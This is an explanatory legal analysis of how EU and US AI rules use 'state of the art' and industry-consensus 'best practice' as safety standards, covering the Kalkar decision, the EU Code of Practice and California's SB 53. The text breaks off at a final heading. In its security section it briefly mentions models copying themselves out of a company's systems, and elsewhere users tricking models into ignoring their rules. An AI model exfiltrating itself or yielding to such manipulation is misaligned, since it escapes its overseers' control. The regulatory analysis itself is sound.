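# Industry consensus as the legal definition of "state-of-the-art" AI safety practice

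## What does "state of the art" mean in law, and why do AI rules rely on it?

Lawmakers use the phrase "state of the art" to set a standard of safety without listing the measures that meet it. A company under such a rule must keep up with the best technique of the day. European law uses the phrase for factory emissions, medical devices, machinery and data protection, and since 2024 for artificial intelligence. Rules for the most capable AI models rely heavily on it and on the related phrase "best practice". Some of those rules define these phrases by industry consensus, meaning agreement among AI companies, shown by what they say or do, about which safety practices are right.

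The phrase "state of the art" responds to an old problem in drafting laws. If a statute lists five tests that a company must run before releasing an AI model, the list goes out of date as soon as researchers find a sixth test that catches something the five miss, and amending a statute is slow. A statute that requires only that models be safe won't go out of date, but engineers can't work from it and companies can't know in advance whether they comply. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) presents the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, as an attempt to get around this problem. Legislators wrote the duties broadly, with terms like "state-of-the-art", and left the detail to documents that are quicker to change.

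Legislators left the term undefined long before they regulated AI. In *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'*, Schmitz reviewed EU law on IT security and found the term in the data protection regulation, the directive on network security and the telecommunications code, with no binding definition in any of them. Schmitz thinks legislators obviously want to leave room for later improvements. But someone outside the legislature then has to decide what the term requires at any given time. Who decides, and how much evidence the decision takes, depends on which of several similar-sounding phrases the legislature chose.

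### Providers, safety frameworks and self-regulation

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, the kind of trained program that runs a leading chatbot or coding agent. A provider is a company that develops such a model and places it on the market. The AI Act puts extra safety duties on providers of "models with systemic risk", its category for the most capable general-purpose models. Its first filter is whether training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By Prović's count, about 33 models were above that line in mid-2025, although the experts who drafted the EU's code of practice for these models wanted to cover only five to fifteen providers. The group is small on either count, which matters for any standard that depends on what practitioners think.

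Some providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote safety frameworks before the EU required them. A safety framework is a provider's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. On its own, it is self-regulation, because the company writes the rules, judges whether it has followed them, and can change them. The promises AI companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024 were also voluntary, and the main sanction for breaking them was public pressure.

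When regulation relies on industry standards, the industry supplies some or all of the content, but the law imposes the duty and an authority can punish a breach (under the AI Act, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for these providers). German cybersecurity law works this way. Operators of critical infrastructure must meet the state of the art, their trade associations may propose a security standard for the sector, and the federal cybersecurity office decides whether to approve it. The water industry won the first approval in August 2017. In a guideline for the German IT security association TeleTrusT, Bartels, Barth and colleagues (2023) note that it remains unclear which criteria the industry used to select its measures, or which ones the office used to approve them. Schmitz argues more bluntly that associations have an interest in getting approval for whatever they already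 regard as best practice, which may fall short of the state of the art.

So a legal duty can carry real penalties even when nobody outside the industry has closely examined what it requires. Whether this happens depends partly on how the duty is worded, and the classic account of such wording comes from a case about a nuclear reactor.

### The Kalkar decision and its three levels

In December 1972 German authorities granted a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder, a reactor that produces plutonium as it runs, at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a licence required every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The state's administrative court thought this standard was too vague for a plutonium reactor and that parliament had a duty to set more concrete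 criteria. The question went to the Constitutional Court.

In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Constitutional Court upheld the statute. Parliament had to make the fundamental decision of whether the country would use nuclear energy, and had done so, but it did not have to specify the precautions. The court reasoned that rigid safety rules, if they could be written at all, would hinder both technical development and the protection of citizens. It was prepared to tolerate some legal uncertainty where the alternative was an impractical rule or no rule. It also held that the worse the possible accident, the lower the probability that an authority may accept. If unforeseen developments call the original decision into question, the constitution may require parliament to reconsider it.

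The judges acknowledged that when a legislature uses open terms, it leaves a "regulatory deficit" that the administration has to make up, followed by the courts if somebody sues. How hard this is depends on which phrase the legislature uses.

"Generally recognized technical rules" is the easiest phrase to apply, because an agency or court need only find out what most practising technicians think. Schmitz adds that the technique must have proven itself in practice but need not be the best one available, and that a published technical standard creates a rebuttable presumption that its contents qualify. The weakness of this test, as the German Constitutional Court noted, is that it lags behind the technology. The law requires a safeguard only after practitioners have widely adopted it.

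"State of the art" removes that delay. A technique can qualify without general recognition or a long record of use, so the legal benchmark moves to the front of technical development. The regulator can no longer rely on what most practitioners accept and has to establish for itself which technique works best. The judges acknowledged that this makes the relevant facts harder to find and assess. Schmitz describes the authority as having to enter into the technicians' controversies.

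The Atomic Energy Act went further still, to "existing scientific knowledge". Schmitz reads this phrase as including the latest scientific findings, whether or not anyone can yet turn them into working equipment. If science shows a precaution to be necessary, its absence counts against the licence even if no such safeguard is on sale.

Practitioners' views are therefore decisive evidence under the weakest of the three phrases and carry less weight under the other two. Even under the weakest, a public authority makes the finding, and a court can review it. Nothing in the judgment lets the reactor's operator define the phrase.

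The legal opinion *Rechtsgutachten Stand der Technik*, written for the Swiss environment agency BAFU, sorts the many technology clauses of EU and Swiss law on the same scale as in Germany and Austria, according to how widely a technique has spread. For the middle level, "state of the art", it also requires that a technique be usable in business practice on economically reasonable terms. Schmitz argues that the scale also suits EU law on IT security, but the statutes themselves do not contain it.

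The scale takes some work to apply because techniques move along it. A new security measure begins as research and becomes state of the art when it reaches the market. It becomes part of the generally accepted rules as it spreads and standards bodies write it down. Eventually experts lose confidence in it, and at that point nobody should use it. Bartels and colleagues place a measure on the scale by asking security experts two groups of questions, one about recognition among specialists and the other about proof in practice. Each question has three possible answers, one for each level. The answers earn points, and the average determines the measure's position. Bartels and colleagues find the border between research and state of the art easy to spot, since market entry marks it, but the border between state of the art and accepted rules is much harder to draw. Organisational measures, as opposed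 to technical ones, often end up as written standards that people call "best practice", which are well proven and rarely modernised. Best practice in this sense is closer to the generally accepted rules than to the state of the art.

The German cybersecurity office, the BSI, is less strict about how companies determine the state of the art. It tells them to look at existing standards or at examples that have succeeded in practice, and it considers a general and conclusive description of the state of the art impossible.

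### The standards bodies' own definitions

Engineers have a definition of "state of the art", though legislators mostly do not. It comes from Guide 2, the basic vocabulary of the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, which ISO/IEC (2004) still list as current. Electropedia's *state of the art* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, reproduces it: a "developed stage of technical capability at a given time" that is based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". Because the findings must be "consolidated", a single striking paper would not be enough, so the Guide's state of the art lags well behind the newest science.

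Electropedia defines a related term, the "acknowledged rule of technology", as a technical provision that "a majority of representative experts" acknowledge as reflecting the state of the art. The state of the art is what technology can do, while an acknowledged rule depends on what experts believe about it, and a majority can be wrong or out of date. Anyone who defines the state of the art by a vote is therefore describing an acknowledged rule, perhaps without noticing.

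The Guide also requires the experts to be representative. A note adds that a standards document is presumed to be an acknowledged rule when it is approved, if its makers worked with the "concerned interests" through consultation and consensus. For AI safety, those interests would presumably include more people than the providers. Kalkar's phrase "practicing technicians" is narrower, and on a narrow reading, such technicians in frontier AI nearly all work for the companies that the rules bind.

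### Product liability and the most advanced knowledge

EU law on defective products sets a standard close to the top of the Kalkar scale. Since 1985 producers have had to pay for damage from defective products without proof of fault. A producer can avoid liability by showing that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the product went into circulation. The leading case on the meaning of this defence is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997).

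Britain worded the defence differently in its own law, letting a producer escape liability if a maker of similar products "might be expected" not to have found the defect. The European Commission objected that this let companies rely on their industry's standard precautions and turned strict liability into liability for carelessness. The judges agreed with much of the Commission's reading of the directive. They held that the defence depends on the objective state of knowledge, "including the most advanced level of such knowledge", rather than on the industry's practices and safety standards or what the particular producer knew. The producer bears the burden of proof. The court softened the test by requiring that the knowledge was accessible at the time, but it left national judges to resolve the difficulties of interpreting "accessible".

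Britain still won the case. The European Court of Justice set a firm test but dismissed the action because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the national wording in a way that conflicted with the directive. A lawyer for an AI company could fairly say that the ruling leaves the meaning of "accessible" very unsettled.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will replace the 1985 directive for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and providers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so both regimes will apply for some time, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) points out.

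The new directive keeps the knowledge defence, with a change that could matter a great deal for AI. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the defence now also covers knowledge that emerges after release, for as long as the product remains within the manufacturer's control, and that a manufacturer keeps control while it can still supply updates. A company that updates its software over the internet would therefore have to keep up with the research for years after launch. Member states may also depart from the defence under tight conditions, in which case the limits of knowledge at the time would not excuse the manufacturer.

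Liability law shows that EU legislators can write a standard that industry habit cannot lower. Unlike safety regulation, however, it decides who pays after an injury, and under the new directive only natural persons can claim.

### One safety test under each standard

In a hypothetical group of ten frontier model providers, two run an extra test before release. They briefly retrain a copy of the model on dangerous tasks to reveal abilities that ordinary questioning does not. Published research supports the test, but the other eight providers do not use it.

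Under a rule that refers to generally accepted practice, the eight developers that omit the test would not be in breach, because a regulator would find it in only two of the ten safety frameworks. The result could change if the regulator also counted university researchers and government testers as practitioners, since a majority of that larger group might favour the test. The answer therefore depends on who counts as a practitioner, and the rule may not specify that.

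Under "state of the art", the number of companies using the test matters less. Use by two companies shows that the test is workable, and the research is evidence that it finds what it is meant to find. The regulator would have to show that it works better than whatever the other eight do instead. Those companies would reply that the published experiments used smaller models, or that their own methods bring out the same abilities, and the regulator would need staff who can judge such claims. Availability could also be a problem, because Bartels and colleagues define the state of the art by what is on the market, and nobody sells this test. However, a published method that any of the eight could copy comes close to meeting that definition. The case would be much weaker if the two companies had kept the method secret. Schmitz treats the state of the art as a purely objective matter, so cost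 would not change whether the test qualifies. Cost could still excuse a particular company, because most statutes also require measures to be proportionate.

Under an "existing scientific knowledge" standard, the regulator does not need to rely on the two companies. If research establishes that the test is a necessary precaution, all ten companies must run it, even if none has tried it before. If research shows that a safeguard is necessary but no one can build it yet, the companies must delay release.

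Suppose one of the eight releases its model, a hidden ability injures someone, and the victim sues under product liability law. The company has to prove that the most advanced accessible knowledge could not have revealed the defect. The published paper makes that very hard, and the company could not defend itself by showing that its seven competitors had skipped the same test.

### "State of the art" in the AI Act

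The AI Act uses the phrase "state of the art" in at least two relevant places, with different wording. Under Article 8, high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or for medical devices, must meet the Act's requirements in light of their purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art" on AI. This wording oddly combines two levels of the Kalkar scale, since "generally acknowledged" belongs to the lowest standard and "state of the art" to the one above it. In Guide 2's terms, the whole expression is close to an acknowledged rule of technology, so the test that two of ten companies use would probably not count.

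Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The article does not say that the state of the art must be generally acknowledged, which suggests a higher standard for the more dangerous models and would fit the Kalkar judges' view that precaution should rise with the stakes. But the word "standardised" suggests that broad acceptance still matters, since a protocol usually becomes a standard only after many people have accepted it. A test that two companies run might reflect the state of the art without being standardised. The reference to the state of the art applies only to evaluation. The same article separately requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, without mentioning the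 state of the art, and to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity.

The Act's list of definitions does not include the term, and courts have had little time to interpret it. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes the postponement of the high-risk duties, which will not apply until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Under the Kalkar model, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models, would decide what the term means, and the Court of Justice would have the final say. The EU's code of practice already has a glossary that ties "best practice" to what the providers themselves accept.

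## How does the EU's Code of Practice turn what providers accept into a benchmark?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that AI companies can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts wrote it over nine months, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), any provider of general-purpose models can use the chapters on transparency and copyright, but the chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few providers of models with systemic risk.

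The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains ten commitments, each with numbered measures, and opens with recitals that explain its aims. The measures seldom prescribe a particular technique. They mostly require techniques of a certain quality, described in terms such as "state-of-the-art" and "appropriate". The chapter's glossary defines these terms and a third on which they depend, "best practice".

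### The three definitions

The glossary defines "best practice" as whatever providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risk at the time. It requires the practice to be "accepted amongst providers" but doesn't specify how many must accept it. They have to agree that the practice is the best, so common use isn't enough. If all of them use a cheap filter while admitting that a better one exists, the cheap filter is common practice but not best practice. A method that few companies use could also qualify, as long as the others accept that it is the best. The providers are the only judges of merit, and the definition doesn't require their opinion to be reasonable or based on evidence.

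The Code defines "state of the art" differently, as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Where the forefront lies is a question of fact, which a regulator or a court could investigate without polling the providers. Their opinion matters only because a method has to go beyond best practice, which their consensus defines. Industry consensus therefore defines the state of the art only indirectly. If the providers all agreed that some weak test was the best available, it would become best practice, but the forefront of research would stay where it was.

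"Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Best practice is the lowest standard the definition mentions, but following it is not automatically enough, because the measure must also suit the risk. For example, the AI Office could accept that every provider considers a certain filter the best one and still find it unsuitable for a model that gives expert help with pathogens.

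Read literally, the definitions mean that a test can stop being state of the art because providers accept it. Suppose a university team publishes the most accurate known test for a dangerous ability, which puts the test at the forefront. Over the next year every provider comes to accept it as the best, and nobody invents a better one. The test is now best practice, so it no longer "goes beyond best practice" and, on the literal wording, is no longer state of the art, even though it is as accurate as before. The AI Office seems unlikely to punish a company for using the best test in existence, and recital (i) supports a less literal reading, because signatories agree there to interpret the measures in light of their purpose. The term "appropriate" raises a similar puzzle, because it covers methods that go beyond the state of the art. If the state of the art is already the forefront, it isn't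 obvious what lies beyond it. Perhaps the drafters were thinking of methods so new that only their inventor has tried them.

### Which duties use which word

The term "best practice" has an effect only through the other two definitions, because no measure in the chapter requires it by name. How far industry consensus affects a duty therefore depends on which of those two definitions the duty uses.

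| Duty | Measure | Quality required |
|---|---|---|
| Creating and updating the safety framework | 1.1, 1.3 | State of the art |
| Model evaluations | 3.2 | At least state of the art |
| Risk modelling (working out how a model could cause harm) | 3.3 | At least state of the art |
| Risk estimation (how likely and how severe) | 3.4 | At least state of the art |
| Risk tiers | 4.1 | Appropriate |
| Safety mitigations | 5.1 | Appropriate |
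| Security mitigations | 6.2 | Appropriate |

Apart from the framework, which covers everything, the Code uses the stricter term for assessing how dangerous a model is and the looser term for deciding what to do about it. A signatory must therefore measure risk with methods at the forefront of the field, but it can protect the public with methods that its competitors accept as the best.

Measure 4.2 lets a signatory go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. One can defend the arrangement on this basis, since a mitigation has to achieve a result, and if a well-known technique achieves it, there is little reason to insist on a newer one. But each signatory writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires it to define measurable risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger further precautions, and at least one tier must lie above what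 the model can do so far. The company decides exactly where to draw the tiers, as long as they are "appropriate". An excellent evaluation might establish that a model gives a novice considerable help with a biological weapon, but whether that is too much help depends on the tiers, and the company can point to what other providers accept to justify where it drew them.

The influence of consensus also varies among the duties that share the word "appropriate". Other providers' opinions matter less for security, because the Code defines that duty most concretely. Signatories must set a security goal that covers, among others, a criminal group equivalent to roughly ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to a million euros on one attack. An appendix lists specific measures, such as multi-factor authentication, encryption of the model's parameters (the numbers that make up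 a trained model) and background checks on staff. A company can substitute other measures only if they achieve the same objective.

The Code gives much less detail on safety mitigations. Measure 5.1 lists examples, including filtering training data, training the model to refuse certain requests and giving access to vetted users first, but none is compulsory. The firmest requirement is that mitigations be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for instance when users try to trick the model into ignoring its rules. To argue that its mitigations are robust enough, a company would naturally cite its peers.

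The evaluation duties, by contrast, include a benchmark that does not depend on what other providers do. Signatories must test a model's abilities with at least state-of-the-art techniques, and they must be at least as skilled at drawing out those abilities as the people who might misuse the model. If criminals learn to get more out of a model than the companies' own testers do, the testers have to catch up, even if providers consider their current methods adequate.

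### Recital (a) and the choice of the lower route

Under the glossary's wording, a signatory required to do something "appropriate" can choose either best practice or the state of the art, provided that the result is suitable. However, signatories recognise in Recital (a) that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk.

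The exception is easy to apply to evaluations. If a model cannot answer elementary questions about virology, a simple quiz shows that it will not help anyone build a virus, and a more sophisticated test would add nothing. The exception is much harder to meet for mitigations, because hardly any filter or refusal training rules out misuse conclusively. If the AI Office read the recital literally, nearly every safety mitigation for a dangerous model would have to be state of the art. "Appropriate" in Measure 5.1 would then mean almost the same as "state-of-the-art", and best practice would matter only for models that pose little danger.

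A company would answer that a recital is not a commitment, that "often" leaves room for exceptions other than the one named, and that under recital (i) a defined term has its glossary meaning. The AI Office could reply that recital (i) also requires signatories to read every measure in light of the aim to reduce systemic risk. Both readings are fair. Recital (a) probably gives the AI Office enough to ask a company why it settled for best practice, but a finding of non-compliance based on that recital alone would be vulnerable in court.

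Under Recital (f), if a provider can demonstrate equal or better safety by different and more efficient means, its method should count as advancing the state of the art and be considered for wider adoption. This protects companies from having to copy their competitors, and it is a sensible way to reward precise safeguards, such as one that blocks weapons research without blocking ordinary biology. However, a more efficient method can also count as an advance without improving safety. Whether it qualifies depends on how convincingly the provider demonstrates equal safety, and the recital does not specify who must be convinced.

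Measure 10.1 requires a signatory that relies on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method to keep track of its reasons for choosing it and give them to the AI Office on request. A company therefore can't wait for an investigation before claiming that it followed best practice. But it doesn't have to collect the reasons in one place or publish them, and the measure does not explicitly require evidence that other providers accept the practice.

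### Benchmarks set by models already on the market

The Code also has a security exemption that does not depend on industry consensus. A model is exempt from the whole security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. Presumably, a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free.

A single company can therefore remove the security duty for every less capable model by releasing a stronger one openly, even if the company has not signed the Code or the open model is unsafe. It is also unclear whether a model counts as "inferior" if it is weaker overall but better at, say, finding flaws in software. The glossary specifies only that the comparison is between single versions of each model.

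Besides theft, the security commitment covers insiders who tamper with a model's training and models that copy themselves out of the company's systems. The existence of a better open model does not obviously make either of these harmless. Article 55 of the AI Act still requires an exempt provider to ensure adequate cybersecurity, so the law may require more of that provider than the Code does.

Older models can also serve as a benchmark. A signatory may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which spares it some work, including outside evaluations. Any model on the market before the Code appeared can be the reference, even without a full risk assessment under the Code, if the signatory knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must not score materially higher on tests of general and dangerous abilities,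 so this option is of little use to a company releasing its most capable model yet.

### What counts as acceptance

The definition of best practice is a single sentence, and a regulator who tried to apply it would soon run into several gaps.

One question is how many providers must agree. "Accepted amongst providers" could mean all of them, most of them, or a respectable group. Unanimity would give every company a veto, and very few practices would qualify. A low threshold would let two incompatible methods both count as "best".

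Another gap is what counts as evidence that a company accepts a practice. A company can praise a practice in its published framework or use it, and may do one without the other. It might describe outside review as the ideal and then skip it to meet a release date, or run a test only because customers expect it, while its own researchers think little of the results. Outsiders can collect published statements more easily, but conduct is probably the better sign of what a company believes, because following a practice takes resources.

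The Code's wording suggests that companies outside it also count, because the definition refers to "providers" rather than "Signatories", the narrower term used in the commitments. The opinions of Meta and Alibaba could therefore count towards best practice, although neither is on the European Commission's list of signatories. That list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. A small company can sign the whole Code without having a model with systemic risk, but its opinion would then not count.

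Finally, the chapter does not make anyone responsible for recording what providers accept. The AI Office is best placed to do so, because signatories must give it their unredacted frameworks and a report on each model. The public sees less, because signatories have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Outsiders can still compile what is public. For example, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) lists excerpts from leading companies' public documents that match each measure in the Code's third draft. Such a record covers only what companies write about their practices, so someone would still have to check what they do.

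### An external review that three of eight providers use

A hypothetical case shows why these gaps matter. Six of the eight providers of models with systemic risk have signed the Code. Before each major release, three of the signatories pay outside experts to review the company's entire written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Code already requires outside testing of models in most cases, but these reviewers also examine the risk tiers, the safeguards and the reasoning that connects them. Two other providers, one of them a signatory, write in their frameworks that such a review is the best check available, but have never commissioned one. The remaining three rely on their own staff and express no view.

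| Whose acceptance counts | What counts as acceptance | Providers that accept the review |
|---|---|---|
| All providers | Use | 3 of 8 |
| Signatories only | Use | 3 of 6 |
| All providers | Use or published endorsement | 5 of 8 |
| Signatories only | Use or published endorsement | 4 of 6 |

If best practice requires only a third of providers, the review passes on all four counts. If it requires a simple majority, the review passes on the two counts that include endorsements and fails on the two based on use. If it requires two thirds, the review passes only on the count of signatories' endorsements, and if it requires unanimity, it fails on all four. The facts are the same in each case, and the definition is compatible with every one of these readings.

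The consequences for the five companies without an outside review depend on which duty the AI Office invokes. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to arrange internal and, "as appropriate", external assurance that their risk management is adequate. If an outside review is best practice, a signatory without one has to defend its own arrangement as equally suitable or argue that its models don't need outside assurance. If the test is what providers actually do, the signatory has a better reply. Five of the eight providers rely on internal checks alone, so it can try to claim that internal checking is the accepted practice. But two of those five have said in print that an outside review is better, which weakens the claim.

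Commitment 1 requires a state-of-the-art framework. Even if the review has not become best practice, it may well be state of the art, because three companies have shown that it is feasible and it goes beyond what the rest accept. The AI Office could then tell the remaining signatories that a framework without the review is behind the state of the art, even though they are in the majority. They would have to argue against the review on its merits, for instance that outside reviewers see too little of the company to find anything its own staff would miss.

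If enough providers do accept the review, it becomes best practice. Under the literal wording, the state of the art must then be something beyond it, perhaps a standing panel of outsiders with the power to delay a release, and even the three pioneers might fall short. The more sensible reading is that a framework with the review remains state of the art until something better exists. The AI Office would have to base that reading on the purpose of the commitment, because it does not follow from the glossary.

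Providers may also have no consensus, which on paper makes their duties harder to meet. If the eight companies were evenly split among several kinds of review, no practice would count as best. A signatory with a duty to do something "appropriate" could not then meet the lowest standard by following best practice, and would have to justify its choice as state of the art or better.

### How the definitions changed during drafting

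The experts wrote three drafts before the final text, and the group whose opinion counts changed along the way.

The Code's first draft (14 November 2024) required "best-in-class" evaluation practices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. That phrase ordinarily means the best performer in a group, which is a different benchmark from what the group agrees on.

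The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), open for comment until 15 January 2025, had no glossary and explained the state of the art separately for different duties. For model evaluations, it meant methods that "the majority of AI safety researchers" would accept as among the best indicators of what a model can do. This wording specifies what share of researchers must agree and includes those outside the companies, two points that the final text leaves open. The draft also excluded tests that had become too easy for current models and any method that the AI Office listed as insufficiently rigorous, even if most researchers accepted them. For elicitation, the benchmark was the best known combination of techniques, with no requirement that a majority of researchers accept it. A framework followed the state of the art if it best reflected "the relevant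 findings of research, technology, and experience" and included the best known procedures, a standard close to the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 2.

The second draft proposed a target of 80% state-of-the-art evaluations for a company's highest risk tier and 50% for its lower tiers. The drafters later dropped such indicators for evaluations because companies could game them too easily.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) introduced industry consensus as a way to establish that a method is "state-of-the-art". Its glossary defined the term as the most up-to-date stage of development in methods. A method qualified as reflecting the forefront if "relevant industry consensus", such as an industry standard, "objectively and reasonably" considered it to do so, or if the AI Office confirmed this in its guidance. The AI Office could also list evaluation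 methods as insufficient, and those could not count as state-of-the-art.

The third draft's glossary did not define "best practice" or "appropriate". Where the draft mentioned best practices for risk tiers, it meant practices that widely recognised international institutions or groups of experts endorse, or AI Office guidance. In the final text, the providers endorse best practice instead.

The final text made three changes with conflicting effects. It stopped defining the state of the art by consensus and made consensus only the level that the state of the art must exceed, which makes the term harder for the industry to control. It also removed the AI Office from the definition. And it lowered the quality required of protective measures. In the third draft, both safety and security mitigations had to be state of the art. Security also had to reach at least the third level on a scale from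 RAND, an American research organisation, which corresponds to protection against well-resourced non-state attackers. In the final text, both kinds of mitigation need only be appropriate, and signatories set their own security goal above a minimum. The third draft's security commitment also lacked the exemption for models weaker than an open one.

The drafters loosened the record-keeping requirements at the same time. The European Commission's third draft required all but small companies to explain, in the report on each model, why they considered each evaluation state of the art. Those companies also had to share best practices with others in the field where necessary to deal with systemic risk. In the final version, the explanation is available to the AI Office on request, and in a recital signatories "recognise" the advantages of sharing methods. Both earlier duties would have made it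 easier to find out what providers accept.

The definition of the state of the art became more independent of the industry between the third draft in March 2025 and the final text in July, but fewer duties now depend on it. For a safety mitigation, the third draft required a provider to meet the consensus on the state of the art, whereas the final text lets it rely on the consensus on best practice. It is uncertain how much the two standards would differ in practice, because the same few companies dominate both.

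### Legal effect and enforcement

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act through other appropriate methods. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

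That confirmation covers the Code as a tool, not the conduct of any company that signs it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states in its objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Before the argument that a safeguard is best practice can protect a company, the AI Office has to agree that providers accept the practice as the best, that it is appropriate for the risk in question, and that the company has kept its commitments overall. Even then, the Office could conclude that the company has breached Article 55. In practice, a regulator that has endorsed the Code would be reluctant to punish a company for following it faithfully, so this last stage is probably the least risky for the company.

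The glossary does not bind providers that have not signed the Code. They have to comply with Article 55 directly, and they cannot rely on the Code's definition of "appropriate" to argue that accepted practice is good enough. The AI Office might still compare their methods with the signatories' when it assesses these providers.

CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the AI Act as product safety legislation that relies heavily on harmonised standards, the technical rules that European standards bodies write. The second and third drafts of the Code described it as an interim measure until such a standard exists for general-purpose models. In the final text, signatories recognise only that they may be able to rely on international standards where these cover the same subjects.

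Since enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines, request information, demand access to a model and order a recall. The power to request information matters most for defining best practice, because the AI Office can now ask several providers about the same safeguard and compare their answers. The AI Office also chairs the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up to help apply the Code consistently. The taskforce would be a natural place to settle what providers accept, although the participating companies would benefit from a less demanding standard.

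The AI Office could fill many of the gaps without a new Code. Under recital (i), signatories agree to interpret the chapter in line with the Office's guidance, so it could announce, for example, that it will treat a practice as accepted once a majority of providers use it. Changing the definition would be slower. Under the third draft, signatories would have to sign any update, and the drafters recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates only in rare cases. What counts as best practice can change without this procedure, whenever providers change what they accept.

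Applying the definitions requires expertise in the field. In a statement published with the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. They praised the existing staff but warned that constant urgent deadlines left nobody assigned to follow developments at the frontier. An office in that position would find it far easier to collect providers' views on best practice than to establish the state of the art itself.

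## How do American laws and agreements use industry consensus?

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. Three states have passed their own, beginning with California in 2025, and the White House has obtained a voluntary agreement from six companies. The statutes in California and New York mention industry consensus without defining it. In the White House agreement, the companies promise to work out standards among themselves.

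### What SB 53 requires of a company

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (ten times the AI Act's threshold) and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

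The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires such a company to write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, the first of which is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Others include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, the use of outside assessors and the protection of unreleased models from theft. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage.

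The company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the other steps it took under the framework.

Only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company risks the penalty if it fails to publish a compliant document, misleads the public about its compliance, does not report a serious incident, or breaks its own framework. Because of the last condition, the promises in a company's framework are now enforceable.

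The penalties are small, though. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, whereas the AI Act's maximum of 3% would be about $15 million. Penalties for several violations would add up, but each would be an even smaller share of revenue for the largest providers, which earn many times the threshold.

### An undefined consensus

A company has to describe its approach to incorporating best practices, which is a much weaker duty than having to incorporate them. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures and asks companies to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company could probably comply by truthfully writing that it had studied its competitors' practices and adopted none of them. If it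 wrote only an empty sentence on the subject, the Attorney General could argue that the framework was incomplete, but the company could fix that by writing a better description without changing its practices.

SB 53 doesn't define "industry-consensus best practices", so, like the EU's Code, it leaves open who must agree and how to tell whether they do. A regulator may have to answer these questions under the Code to decide whether a safeguard is good enough, but no duty in California depends on the answers, so a court may never consider them.

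In the law's introductory findings, the California Legislature found that the major AI companies had already made publishing safety frameworks "an industry best practice", although not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The legislators thus inferred a best practice from the leading companies' conduct despite their uneven reporting, and a judge might do the same. However, the findings impose no duties, and in the law's only other mention of best practice, companies are encouraged, "but not required", to match or exceed it in their reports on new models.

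Nobody is responsible for keeping the term "best practice" up to date either. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to revise the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, but it does not have to review this term. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should let agencies set formal standards and hold companies to them. The advocacy group would let those standards draw on best practices that emerge from the industry's own commitments. The industry would still supply much of the content, but an agency would choose what to make compulsory.

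### Why a thin framework is easier to keep

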